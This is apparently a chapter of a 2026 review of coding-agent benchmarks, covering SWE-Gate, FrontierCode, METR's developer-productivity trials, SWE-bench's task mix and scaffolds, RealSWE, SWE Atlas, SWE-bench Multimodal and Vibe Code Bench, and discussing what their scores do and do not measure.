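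In one task, the program silently accepts a type of data that it can't handle. The repair has to raise an error, and the reviewer requires the error message to name the type. A repair with a vague message passes the functional test but fails the constraint test. Every task comes with one repair that passes only the functional tests and one that passes the constraint tests too, which shows that the requirement is separate from the bug and possible to meet. The benchmark has 303 tasks from 75 Python projects, and people inspected all of them.

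Four models attempted the tasks with the requirement stated in their instructions. Of their 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) broke the requirement. GPT-5.5, the best of the four, fixed the bug in 227 tasks but met the requirement in only 160 of those.

The 34.3% figure can't be applied to ordinary patches, because He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair would break the requirement. GPT-5.5 broke the requirement in 67 of its 227 working repairs even though it was written down, unlike the project customs that an agent may break without knowing about them. The three stronger models had particular trouble when a reviewer wanted the fix to cover more than the reported case.

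GPT-5.5 met both conditions on 52.8% of tasks when the instructions stated the requirement and on 41.3% when He and colleagues left it out. The other three models also did better with it stated, though the gains were smaller. But stating it may have made the basic repair harder. GPT-5.4-mini fixed the bug in 61.7% of tasks with the requirement and 71.6% without it. Each model tried each task only once with the requirement and once without, so chance could explain some of these differences.

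### Standards written by maintainers

SWE-Gate leaves out readability and design, which are hard to test by running code. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tries to include them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent must infer more of the maintainer's wishes from the code.

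For each task, the maintainer writes a list of weighted criteria. Some are blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, such as producing the correct result or leaving unrelated files unchanged. Others cover qualities like style, and failing them would not necessarily stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

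Several of the checks go beyond the usual hidden tests. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. It can limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model grades readability and fit with the project's conventions, and can also adapt the hidden tests to the function names the agent chose, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because its names differ.

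One task shows how demanding a blocker can be. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the standard error stream, `std::cerr`. The output is identical, but if a developer later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. The objection is reasonable, but in a real review it would probably prompt a short comment and a quick fix.

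Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks with 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in neighbouring code.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
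| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These scores can differ from the share of patches that a maintainer would merge, because a patch that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points on style. The average score therefore can't be higher than the share of patches that meet every blocking criterion, so Claude Opus 5.5 met them all in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and possibly in many more.

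The standard may also be higher than the one the projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because reviewers found cases the original had overlooked. Some of those merged changes might score zero. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches they saw. Without a similar figure for human patches on FrontierCode, it is hard to say how far 45.5% falls short of a competent developer's first attempt.

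Cognition has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a product to improve software engineering with agents, which its announcement calls "far from solved". It keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check them for faults. Its claim that the benchmark is 81% more accurate than others is also unclear. Lu and colleagues apply the figure in one place to wrong patches that pass, compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another to all grading errors, compared with leading benchmarks.

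### How far to trust a model as judge

Where FrontierCode uses a model to grade code quality, the score depends on that model's judgment. He et al. avoided model judges in SWE-Gate because such judges can be subjective and biased. For example, a judge might rate code that resembles its own more highly, which would favour agents built on the same model.

Cognition has each task's author test the grading criteria. The author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, writes a valid alternative to make sure the criteria accept it, and writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out properly. These checks should catch crude errors, but they cover only the cases the author anticipates, and agents will produce others. The most useful figure would be how often the judge agrees with maintainers on patches that agents wrote, but Lu and colleagues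 don't report it.

METR (2026) analyzed its staff's work with Claude Code and had GPT-5 estimate how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The model's estimates correlated well with 34 human estimates (0.83 on a logarithmic scale), but most were too high, partly because GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful unless the user explicitly complained. Estimating time is different from reviewing code, but a code judge that was consistently too lenient could still rank models correctly while overstating the share of acceptable patches. FrontierCode's ranking is therefore probably more reliable than its percentages.

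### Whether agents save developers time

Acceptable patches are useful mainly if they save people work. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested whether AI tools save work in a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed real issues from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 issues, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported their working time, including revisions after review, so the trial measured the effort of making code acceptable as well as making it work.

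Developers' average task time was 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

METR notes in its maintainer study that the best models of that period could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The two results are compatible because developers who know a million-line project well have less to gain from help, and an agent's draft needs more corrections to meet such a project's high standards. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to other settings or later models.

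METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of a speed-up this time. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both ranges include zero.

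The researchers consider these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and those were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit. This supports the suspicion that holding back tasks lowered the estimates.

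Since then METR has tried cheaper methods, each with its own bias. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Respondents can't easily know what they would have done without AI, and the first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates. The analysis of Claude Code sessions estimated time savings at 1.5 to 13 times for seven staff members, but METR treats this as a loose upper limit, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

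The newest design fixes the task in advance. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, which made them 1.8 times as fast. A fixed task stops people from choosing convenient work, but this was a pilot with one task, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI. Running time is also easy to measure, so the result is weak evidence about code that has to satisfy a maintainer.

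Evidence from everyday work is less encouraging. In June 2026, US export controls cut developers off from Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of those using it in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8. Their merge rates barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. Starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect than moving to a better model. Merge rates don't measure how long each change took or how valuable it was, so a better model could still have saved time or made the changes more valuable.

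Writing code faster can also shift work to reviewers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

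## How much of a software agent's work a repair task covers

A typical task in SWE-bench Verified is a bug fix of a few lines in a well-known Python project. Brand and Denain report in their analysis for Epoch AI that nearly half of the 500 tasks come from Django and over 80% come from the five largest projects. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, requests for new features 9%, and refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 4%.

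Most of the fixes are also quick. Brand and Denain compared the time estimates of OpenAI's reviewers, which assumed an engineer who knew the code, with the size of the reference fixes:

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

The real times may be longer than the estimates. When METR had engineers fix four tasks from the shortest group, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and nobody recorded how well those engineers knew the projects. The order of the groups still looks sound, because the fixes get larger as the estimates rise.

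A pass rate counts every task equally, so even among repairs it doesn't measure the share of working time that an agent's successes cover. If each task takes the midpoint of its time range, and the three longest take five hours each, the 45 tasks of over an hour account for about 39% of the total time. An agent that failed only those 45 would score 91%.

SWE-bench is biased towards small repairs because large redesigns and vague requests rarely pass its task filters and OpenAI's review.

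### Work before and after the repair

By the time an agent receives a SWE-bench task, other people have done much of the engineering. A user noticed the problem and described it, a maintainer agreed that it needed fixing, and a developer decided what the corrected program should do and wrote tests for it. The agent only has to find the fault and change the code, though that can be difficult.

Suppose a customer wants a billing program to "support euros". An engineer has to find out whether old invoices should change, which day's exchange rate applies and who may override it. A hidden test can check the result only after somebody has settled these questions. The engineer also has to choose a design that colleagues can extend to a third currency, write the tests, review other people's changes to the same code and keep the program running as its libraries change.

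Berndt and colleagues examined what the nine coding benchmarks in the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon are supposed to measure. They excluded one because its announcement gave too little information. Of the remaining eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual came with an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure. For the other six, including FrontierCode and the web-development benchmark Vibe Code Bench, one of the researchers inferred the ability from the description of the tasks. Seven of the eight report a pass rate.

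The label inferred for SWE-bench Pro was "software development capability", although its tests check only whether a change to a repository works. Berndt and colleagues argue that writing code that passes tests doesn't necessarily show that an agent can understand requirements, design a system, or review or maintain code.

They also caution that they identified threats to validity and did not prove any benchmark invalid. They recorded what each publication claimed and reported, but did not systematically audit the evidence behind it. A benchmark could sample an ability well without naming it, but a reader who doesn't know what a score is supposed to represent can't judge whether the tasks cover it.

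### Repairs without an agent

Bug fixes follow such a regular pattern that a program can set out the steps in advance. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built a system in which the language model, GPT-4o, never chooses its next action:

1. **Locating.** The model sees the issue and a list of the project's files, and names the suspicious ones. A search for code with a similar meaning adds more. The model then picks out classes and functions from an outline of those files, and finally the places to edit.
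2. **Repairing.** The system repeats the last narrowing step to get four sets of places, and the model writes ten patches for each, 40 in all.
3. **Checking.** The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. The system runs one of these and the project's existing tests on the patches, drops the ones that do worse and submits the most common of the rest.

Agentless solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent, with the same model, solved 18.3% at $2.53 per task. Several commercial systems solved more, up to 43%, but some of them had borrowed from Agentless. Agentless's checking step was fairly crude. For 213 of the 300 tasks, the model wrote a test that appeared to reproduce the bug, but only 94 of those tests passed when the reference fix was applied.

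OpenAI also used Agentless, which isn't an agent, to obtain GPT-4o's 33.2% on Verified, one of the best-known early scores on a benchmark for agents. GPT-4o had scored 23% with SWE-agent, according to Brand and Denain. Agentless stayed in use after agents improved. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with Agentless in 2025, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) adopted a version with a simpler locating step.

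The early agents planned poorly, so their loss to a fixed plan reflects their weakness as much as the nature of the tasks. Agents have since scored far above 32%, and exploring freely should help them on repairs that don't fit the fixed plan. But Agentless passed nearly a third of Lite without being able to plan or recover from a mistake, so passing a small bug-fix task is weak evidence that a system has those abilities. Tasks whose steps nobody can write down beforehand would test them better.

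### One model in several scaffolds

The scaffold can change a score as much as a new model does. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 134 submissions to the Verified leaderboard from 2023 to 2025. Among models submitted with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds. By comparison, the top thirty submissions were all within 8.8 points of each other.

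These gaps don't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because different teams made the submissions at different times and with different amounts of effort. Even repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. The ranking of Agentless and an agent from the company EPAM also reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so nobody can subtract a fixed scaffold effect to get a score for the model alone.

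Newer comparisons of scaffolds find effects ranging from huge to almost zero. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Tessl, collects Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a small version of Verified. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about software that runs AI models for many users, compares companies' own scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tests three models in three scaffolds each.

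| Benchmark | Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-agent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 79.8% (ForgeCode) |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 84.1% (Pi) | 91.6% (OpenCode) |
| SWE-Serve | Claude Opus 5 | 69.8% (Claude Code) | 75.5% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| SWE-Serve | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6% (Codex) | 75.5% (mini-SWE-agent) |
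| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 96.0% (Pi) | 97.7% (OpenCode) |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 96.6% (Pi) |

The differences at the bottom are small partly because a model that solves 96% of the tasks has little left to gain, and partly because the scaffolds all suit the work. In the Pro V2 experiment, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The scaffold mattered more for token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

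Strong models therefore seem to need little help from the scaffold on ordinary repairs, and a minimal one gives a fair comparison. This may not hold for other work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across different scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing research results but only 0.15 on one about using websites, with wide uncertainty around both.

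### Short requests in place of bug reports

People who use coding agents rarely write requests that resemble GitHub issues. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) started with 718 opening requests from real sessions between developers and agents. In 88% of them, the user stated the problem and little else, for example "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the tasks in Verified and Pro contain so little information. The rest also describe the desired behaviour, the steps that reproduce the fault or the software versions involved.

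Kim and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of 381 tasks from the two benchmarks to resemble real users' requests. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the sentences of each description by the kind of information they contained and rephrase them in a casual style, then kept only what a real user would typically include. The code and the reference fixes stayed the same. All seven models they tested did worse on the rewritten tasks, by 6.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3 from 34.1% to 30.1%. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second.

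When four of the models received all the original information in casual language, their scores on bug fixes didn't change on average. Leaving out the reproduction steps and software versions also made no measurable difference, which is surprising given how often projects demand them. But removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered scores by 8 points.

Some of those failures may be unfair to the agents. When a request no longer states the desired behaviour, a patch can follow a sensible interpretation of the request and still fail tests based on the original issue. In practice, the agent would ask what the user wanted, or the user would look at the result and explain, but a one-shot benchmark allows neither. The experiment also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at guessing what people mean.

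*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) comes closer to a real session by including a simulated user. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of its tasks with a neutral user. With a fussier user, who extended the session to about seven exchanges, they solved 25.3% and 22.7%. Some failures came from forgetting an earlier requirement, and others from breaking working code to satisfy a new one. A repair task with a single fixed description can't reveal either problem.

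### Tests of other programming work

*SWE Atlas*, from Scale AI, has 284 tasks of three kinds that issue-based benchmarks largely omit: 124 questions about how a program works, 90 assignments to write tests and 70 refactorings.

One question concerns SimpleLogin, a program that forwards email through aliases. The agent has to explain why replies sometimes reach the wrong user, and back up the explanation by running the program. GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent test replies and showed one going to the wrong person. But it failed the task because it never tried an address that matched no contact, which was one of the observations the graders required.

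To grade a set of tests, the benchmark's software runs it twice, first on the working program and then after replacing the relevant code with a version that does nothing. Good tests pass the first time and fail the second. A language model acting as a judge also checks that the tests cover the important cases. For refactorings, the grader runs the project's tests and the judge looks for leftovers such as old functions that nothing uses. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactorings on the tests alone, but the best model in the same minimal scaffold passed 38.6% when the judge's required criteria also counted.

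The highest overall scores in May 2026 were 43.5% for GPT-5.4 in Codex and 41.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Each solved only 29.2% of the tasks on all three attempts. *AgentRadio* (2026) reports that models above 80% on SWE-bench answer only about 35% of the SWE Atlas questions. This gap doesn't show that the models are worse at understanding code than at repairing it, because an answer fails if it misses a single required point, even though an incomplete explanation can be quite useful to a colleague, more so than a half-finished repair.

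Terminal-Bench covers some of the work that surrounds writing code. The agent receives an instruction in English and a computer environment that it controls by typing commands, and hidden tests check the final state of that environment. According to Gorinova and colleagues, a solution usually involves inspecting files, running programs, changing code or settings, and recovering from mistakes. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, each with an estimate of how long an expert would need.

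These tasks cover a wider range than bug fixing, and some, such as the one about harmony in the style of Bach, aren't programming at all. This breadth makes the score harder to interpret because the tasks have little in common except the command line. Each task still starts with a settled goal and ends in a state that a program can check. Neither SWE Atlas nor Terminal-Bench requires an agent to work out what a customer wants or to maintain its own design for a year.

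### Agreement with other measures

Repair scores could still indicate how well agents do untested work if the two rise and fall together, and some evidence suggests that they do. METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, come mainly from a separate collection of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) checked the main result using SWE-bench Verified and its time estimates. The horizon also grew exponentially on Verified, and did so faster, doubling in under three months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update of November 2026 found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting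 harder to measure.

Models can also keep a similar ranking when the task changes. In RealSWE, the seven models' rankings before and after the rewriting have a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. A large rise in scores on a repair benchmark is therefore a reasonable sign that models have improved at more than fixing those particular bugs. Brand and Denain add that a near-perfect score on Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects by themselves, which is valuable even if only part of the job.

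However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so their agreement with SWE-bench Verified is agreement between similar kinds of work. METR's November update also included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

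Two abilities can improve at the same rate from very different starting points, so their growth rates alone don't reveal the gap between them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in March 2025 the time horizon for operating websites and desktop programs was about 50 times shorter than in other fields, although it was doubling at a similar rate. Growth rates are easier to measure than horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

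Agreement in ranking has the same limitation. If three agents solve 60%, 70% and 80% of a set of repairs and 6%, 7% and 8% of a set of design tasks, the two scores correlate perfectly, but the best agent still fails 92% of the design tasks. Correlations are easy to find across several generations of models, because newer models tend to be better at most things. Models from the same period can have different strengths. On SWE Atlas, in the same scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better than GLM 5 at writing tests (30.3% against 28.7%) but much worse at refactoring (10.0% against 24.2%).

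To read a score as a share of real work, one would need the success rate on each kind of work and the time that engineers spend on it. The share of working time an agent could cover is then

share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each w is the fraction of working time that goes to one kind of task and each p is the fraction of that time the agent's successes would cover. The w's add up to 1. Suppose repairs take 20% of an engineer's time and the agent can handle 95% of that. Repairs then contribute 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. If the agent can do none of the other work, its share is 19%, and if it can do all of it, 99%. A better repair benchmark would make the 95% more accurate but would barely narrow that range.

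## Programming tasks that include images and user interfaces

Most of the benchmarks described so far give an agent a task in words and run tests on the code it writes. But many programs have visual output, and someone who repairs a website or a map has to check what appears on the screen. Although the code is still text, this work can require vision in three ways. The task can contain an image, such as a screenshot of a bug. The program's output may have to look right, as a chart does. Or the agent may have to click through the finished program as a user would to find out whether it works.

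Even SWE-bench Verified contains some images. OpenAI reprints the user's issue from pylint-4551, the task about type hints in pyreverse's diagrams, and the issue includes a screenshot under the words "Output of pyreverse". A developer who opens the issue on GitHub sees the picture, but a text-only agent gets a web address and the label "classes_test". The agent loses little in this case, because the user also writes that the output should contain `a : String`. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-bench Multimodal*, found images in only 5.6% of the original SWE-bench tasks.

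### Bug reports with pictures

Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench Multimodal from bugs whose reports or tests included images. They chose 17 popular JavaScript projects on GitHub that produce visual output, including OpenLayers (for maps), Chart.js (for charts) and Carbon (IBM's library of web interface components).

The 17 projects had about 135,000 pull requests, and 1,478 were linked to an issue and had an image or video in the issue or the tests. The team got the old code and its tests running for 679 of them. They then removed tasks whose tests gave different results from run to run, and 24 that they judged impossible, which left 619.

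Nearly half of the 862 images in the issues are screenshots of web pages. Others show code, diagrams, error messages or maps. In one task, a user of Prism, a program that colours code on web pages, complains that quotation marks are "highlighted as punctuation". The screenshot shows which marks the user means and that they have turned grey.

Yang and colleagues judged the image necessary in 83.5% of the 557 tasks whose issue includes one. They use "necessary" loosely, since they concede that an experienced maintainer might guess the fault in the Prism example or reproduce it. In their experiment on about 100 tasks set aside for development, SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16% with the images and 13% without them. With GPT-4o, it solved 11% and 8%. On the tasks where the team had judged the images necessary, Claude still solved 8.8% without them, compared with 17.6% with them. These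 differences amount to a handful of tasks, but they suggest that the text was enough for most of the tasks that 2024 models solved.

### Tests that compare screenshots

Most of the 619 tasks use only ordinary tests, which don't check how the repaired program looks, even when the issue includes an image. In 69 tasks from Chart.js and OpenLayers, the tests also draw the chart or map in a browser, take a screenshot and compare it pixel by pixel with a stored one.

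Requiring a new screenshot to match the stored one exactly would be too strict, because browsers draw the same page slightly differently. Developers can allow small differences and leave out areas that change, such as a timestamp. Screenshot tests can catch a label that covers part of a chart, which a test of the function's return value could easily miss. But the stored screenshot also includes one developer's choices. If the issue doesn't give the exact width of a line, a sensible repair could fail for drawing it slightly thicker, much as a correct pylint patch can fail for using a different function name.

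In image-to-code tasks, the picture is the whole specification. Yang and colleagues cite *Plot2Code* (2024), which tests how well models write code from pictures of scientific plots. The grader has to decide how closely the copy must match the original, and whether a wrong colour matters as much as a wrong data point.

### Why scores fell outside Python

The best systems in the original study solved 12.2% of SWE-bench Multimodal's 517 test tasks. At about the same time, the best score on SWE-bench Lite was 43%. It would be easy to conclude that the models couldn't understand the pictures, but the tasks differ in several other ways:

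| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference fixes that change several types of code file | None | 28% |
| Reference fixes confined to one file | 83% | 40% |
| Reference fixes confined to one function | 65% | 32.5% |
| Tasks estimated to take over an hour | 22% | 44% |

The software around the models was also designed for Python. Agentless, the system with a fixed sequence of steps, solved none of the development tasks until the team spent 15 hours writing a new program to find functions and classes in JavaScript. Even then, in one task, the program failed to recognise a component named `Tab` because the developer had defined it in a style that Python code rarely uses. The model then wrote a new `Tab` instead of making a small change to the old one. When Yang and colleagues showed GPT-4o the raw code, it identified the right component, so neither vision nor the model's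 knowledge of JavaScript caused this failure.

The overall score also hides large differences between projects. SWE-agent with GPT-4o solved 51.9% of the OpenLayers tasks and 27.8% of those from bpmn-js, a diagram editor. These two projects account for 56 of the 63 tasks it solved. It solved only 1.5% of the 134 Carbon tasks, the largest group. A system that wrote its patch in a single reply, without exploring the code, still solved 30.4% of the OpenLayers tasks, so many of them must have been fairly easy. At least half of the OpenLayers tasks also have no pass-to-pass tests.

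Scores have since risen a great deal. Claude Opus 5 reached 59.4% in July 2026, up from 38.4% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. The unofficial wiki jc-aiwiki.pages.dev lists results from Anthropic's June 2026 report for Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without its extra safeguards. Mythos 5 solved 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified, 92.2% of SWE-bench Multilingual, 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro and 54.9% of SWE-bench Multimodal.

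Mythos 5 scored only about three points lower on Multilingual, which has no Python tasks, than on Verified. An unfamiliar language is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 41-point gap between Verified and Multimodal. Larger repairs may explain more, since Pro also has large reference fixes and the model scored 15 points lower there than on Verified. That still leaves a 25-point gap between Pro and Multimodal.

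Images could account for some of those 25 points, but so could unfair tests. Yang and colleagues checked by hand for impossible tasks, but OpenAI's audits of Verified and Pro found many faults that earlier reviewers had missed. Running a 2026 model on the same tasks with and without the images, as Yang and colleagues did with older models, would measure the effect of vision much better than comparing benchmarks.

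Not all companies report a score for SWE-bench Multimodal. Of the three model reports that Berndt and colleagues examined in October 2026, only the one for Claude Opus 5.5 included it.

### Web applications tested by clicking

An agent that repairs a web page can check its work by opening the page, but agents in 2024 gained little from being able to look at a running program. Yang and colleagues gave one version of SWE-agent a browser and a screenshot tool. GPT-4o used them in 38.3% of the development tasks, taking an average of 7.5 screenshots in each of those. It scored 12.2% on the test tasks, compared with 12.0% with the original SWE-agent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse with the new tools than without them. Almost three times as many development runs hit their cost limit with the new tools.

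Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Code Bench*, graded agents partly by operating the programs they built. The benchmark, from Vals AI, has 100 descriptions of web applications for an agent to build from scratch, including a habit tracker, a service for finding parking spaces and a tool for approving a company's purchases. GPT-5 drafted the descriptions and tests, and two product managers edited them. They kept the descriptions short and free of technical language, like requests from someone who can't program.

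The agent has up to five hours, a command line, a browser and test versions of payment and email services. It must use a prescribed set of web technologies so that the grader can start every application in the same way. A second agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and can see the screen, then opens the finished application and follows written workflows. One workflow, for a social media site, is to create an account, publish a post, comment on it and sign out. The 964 workflows contain 10,131 steps, or about ten each.

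The grader marks each step as passed or failed, and a workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps do. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over the 50 applications in the test set. If an application doesn't start, all its workflows fail.

Tran and colleagues chose the 90% rule to forgive small errors, but the rule weights every step equally. A ten-step workflow passes with one failed step, even if that step was the payment the workflow was meant to check. If a workflow has nine steps, a single misplaced button can fail it, because eight out of nine is only 88.9%.

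In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest score of 16 models:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 14.9% |

Newer models have probably passed these scores. Google has since included the benchmark in its report on Gemini 4 Argon, according to Berndt and colleagues.

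Tran and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 are only 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench but 42.7 points apart here. Part of the larger gap may come from the set-up, because MiniMax M2.5 was one of three models that had to use the browser without seeing the page.

On 20 of the applications, turning vision off lowered the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro but made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. All three still did better than the open-weight models. Most failures weren't visual. Among workflows that failed in applications that had started properly, 46.7% failed because a requested feature was missing, 20.4% because of problems with accounts or logging in, and only 6.0% because something didn't appear on the page or the grader couldn't get from one page to another.

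Models that used the browser more while building tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 16 models. GPT-5.2 used it 26.4 times per application and GPT-5.2-Codex 9.4 times, and Tran and colleagues attribute the large gap between their scores to this difference. They may be right, but they didn't vary the amount of testing while keeping the model the same, so it may be that better models are more thorough in general.

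### Mistakes by the browser agent

A browser agent can misjudge an application by overlooking a button and reporting a missing feature, or by accepting a "saved" message when the program has saved nothing. To find out how often this happens, Tran and colleagues had three reviewers carry out the same workflows by hand in 18 applications, with two reviewers assigned to each application. The reviewers didn't know which model had built an application or what the other graders had decided.

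Any two reviewers agreed on 88.6% to 93.6% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the official grader, agreed with the reviewers on 86.4% on average, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on only 36.1%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so GPT-5.2 must have erred systematically, perhaps by marking steps as failed when it hadn't managed to carry them out. It cost $0.09 per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may have given up early. Yet GPT-5.2 was among the best models at building the applications, so a model that programs well doesn't necessarily check programs well.

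Agreement of 86% on single steps sounds reassuring, but the benchmark scores whole workflows. Suppose the grader is wrong about 14% of steps, independently of one another, and a workflow has ten steps that all work. The workflow fails if the grader makes two or more mistakes, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.86^10 − 10 × 0.14 × 0.86^9 ≈ 0.42

The real rate of unfair failures should be much lower, because some of the disagreements are reviewers' mistakes and others are steps the grader wrongly passed. The grader's mistakes also tend to fall in the same workflow, since a grader that can't log in will fail every step that follows. Agreement on whole workflows would be more useful, but Tran and colleagues measured agreement only on steps.

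They also had the grader repeat its work five times on a smaller set of finished applications. The average scores had standard errors of only 1 to 3 points, so random variation in the grading matters little when the gap between models is large. But repeating the grading can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time.

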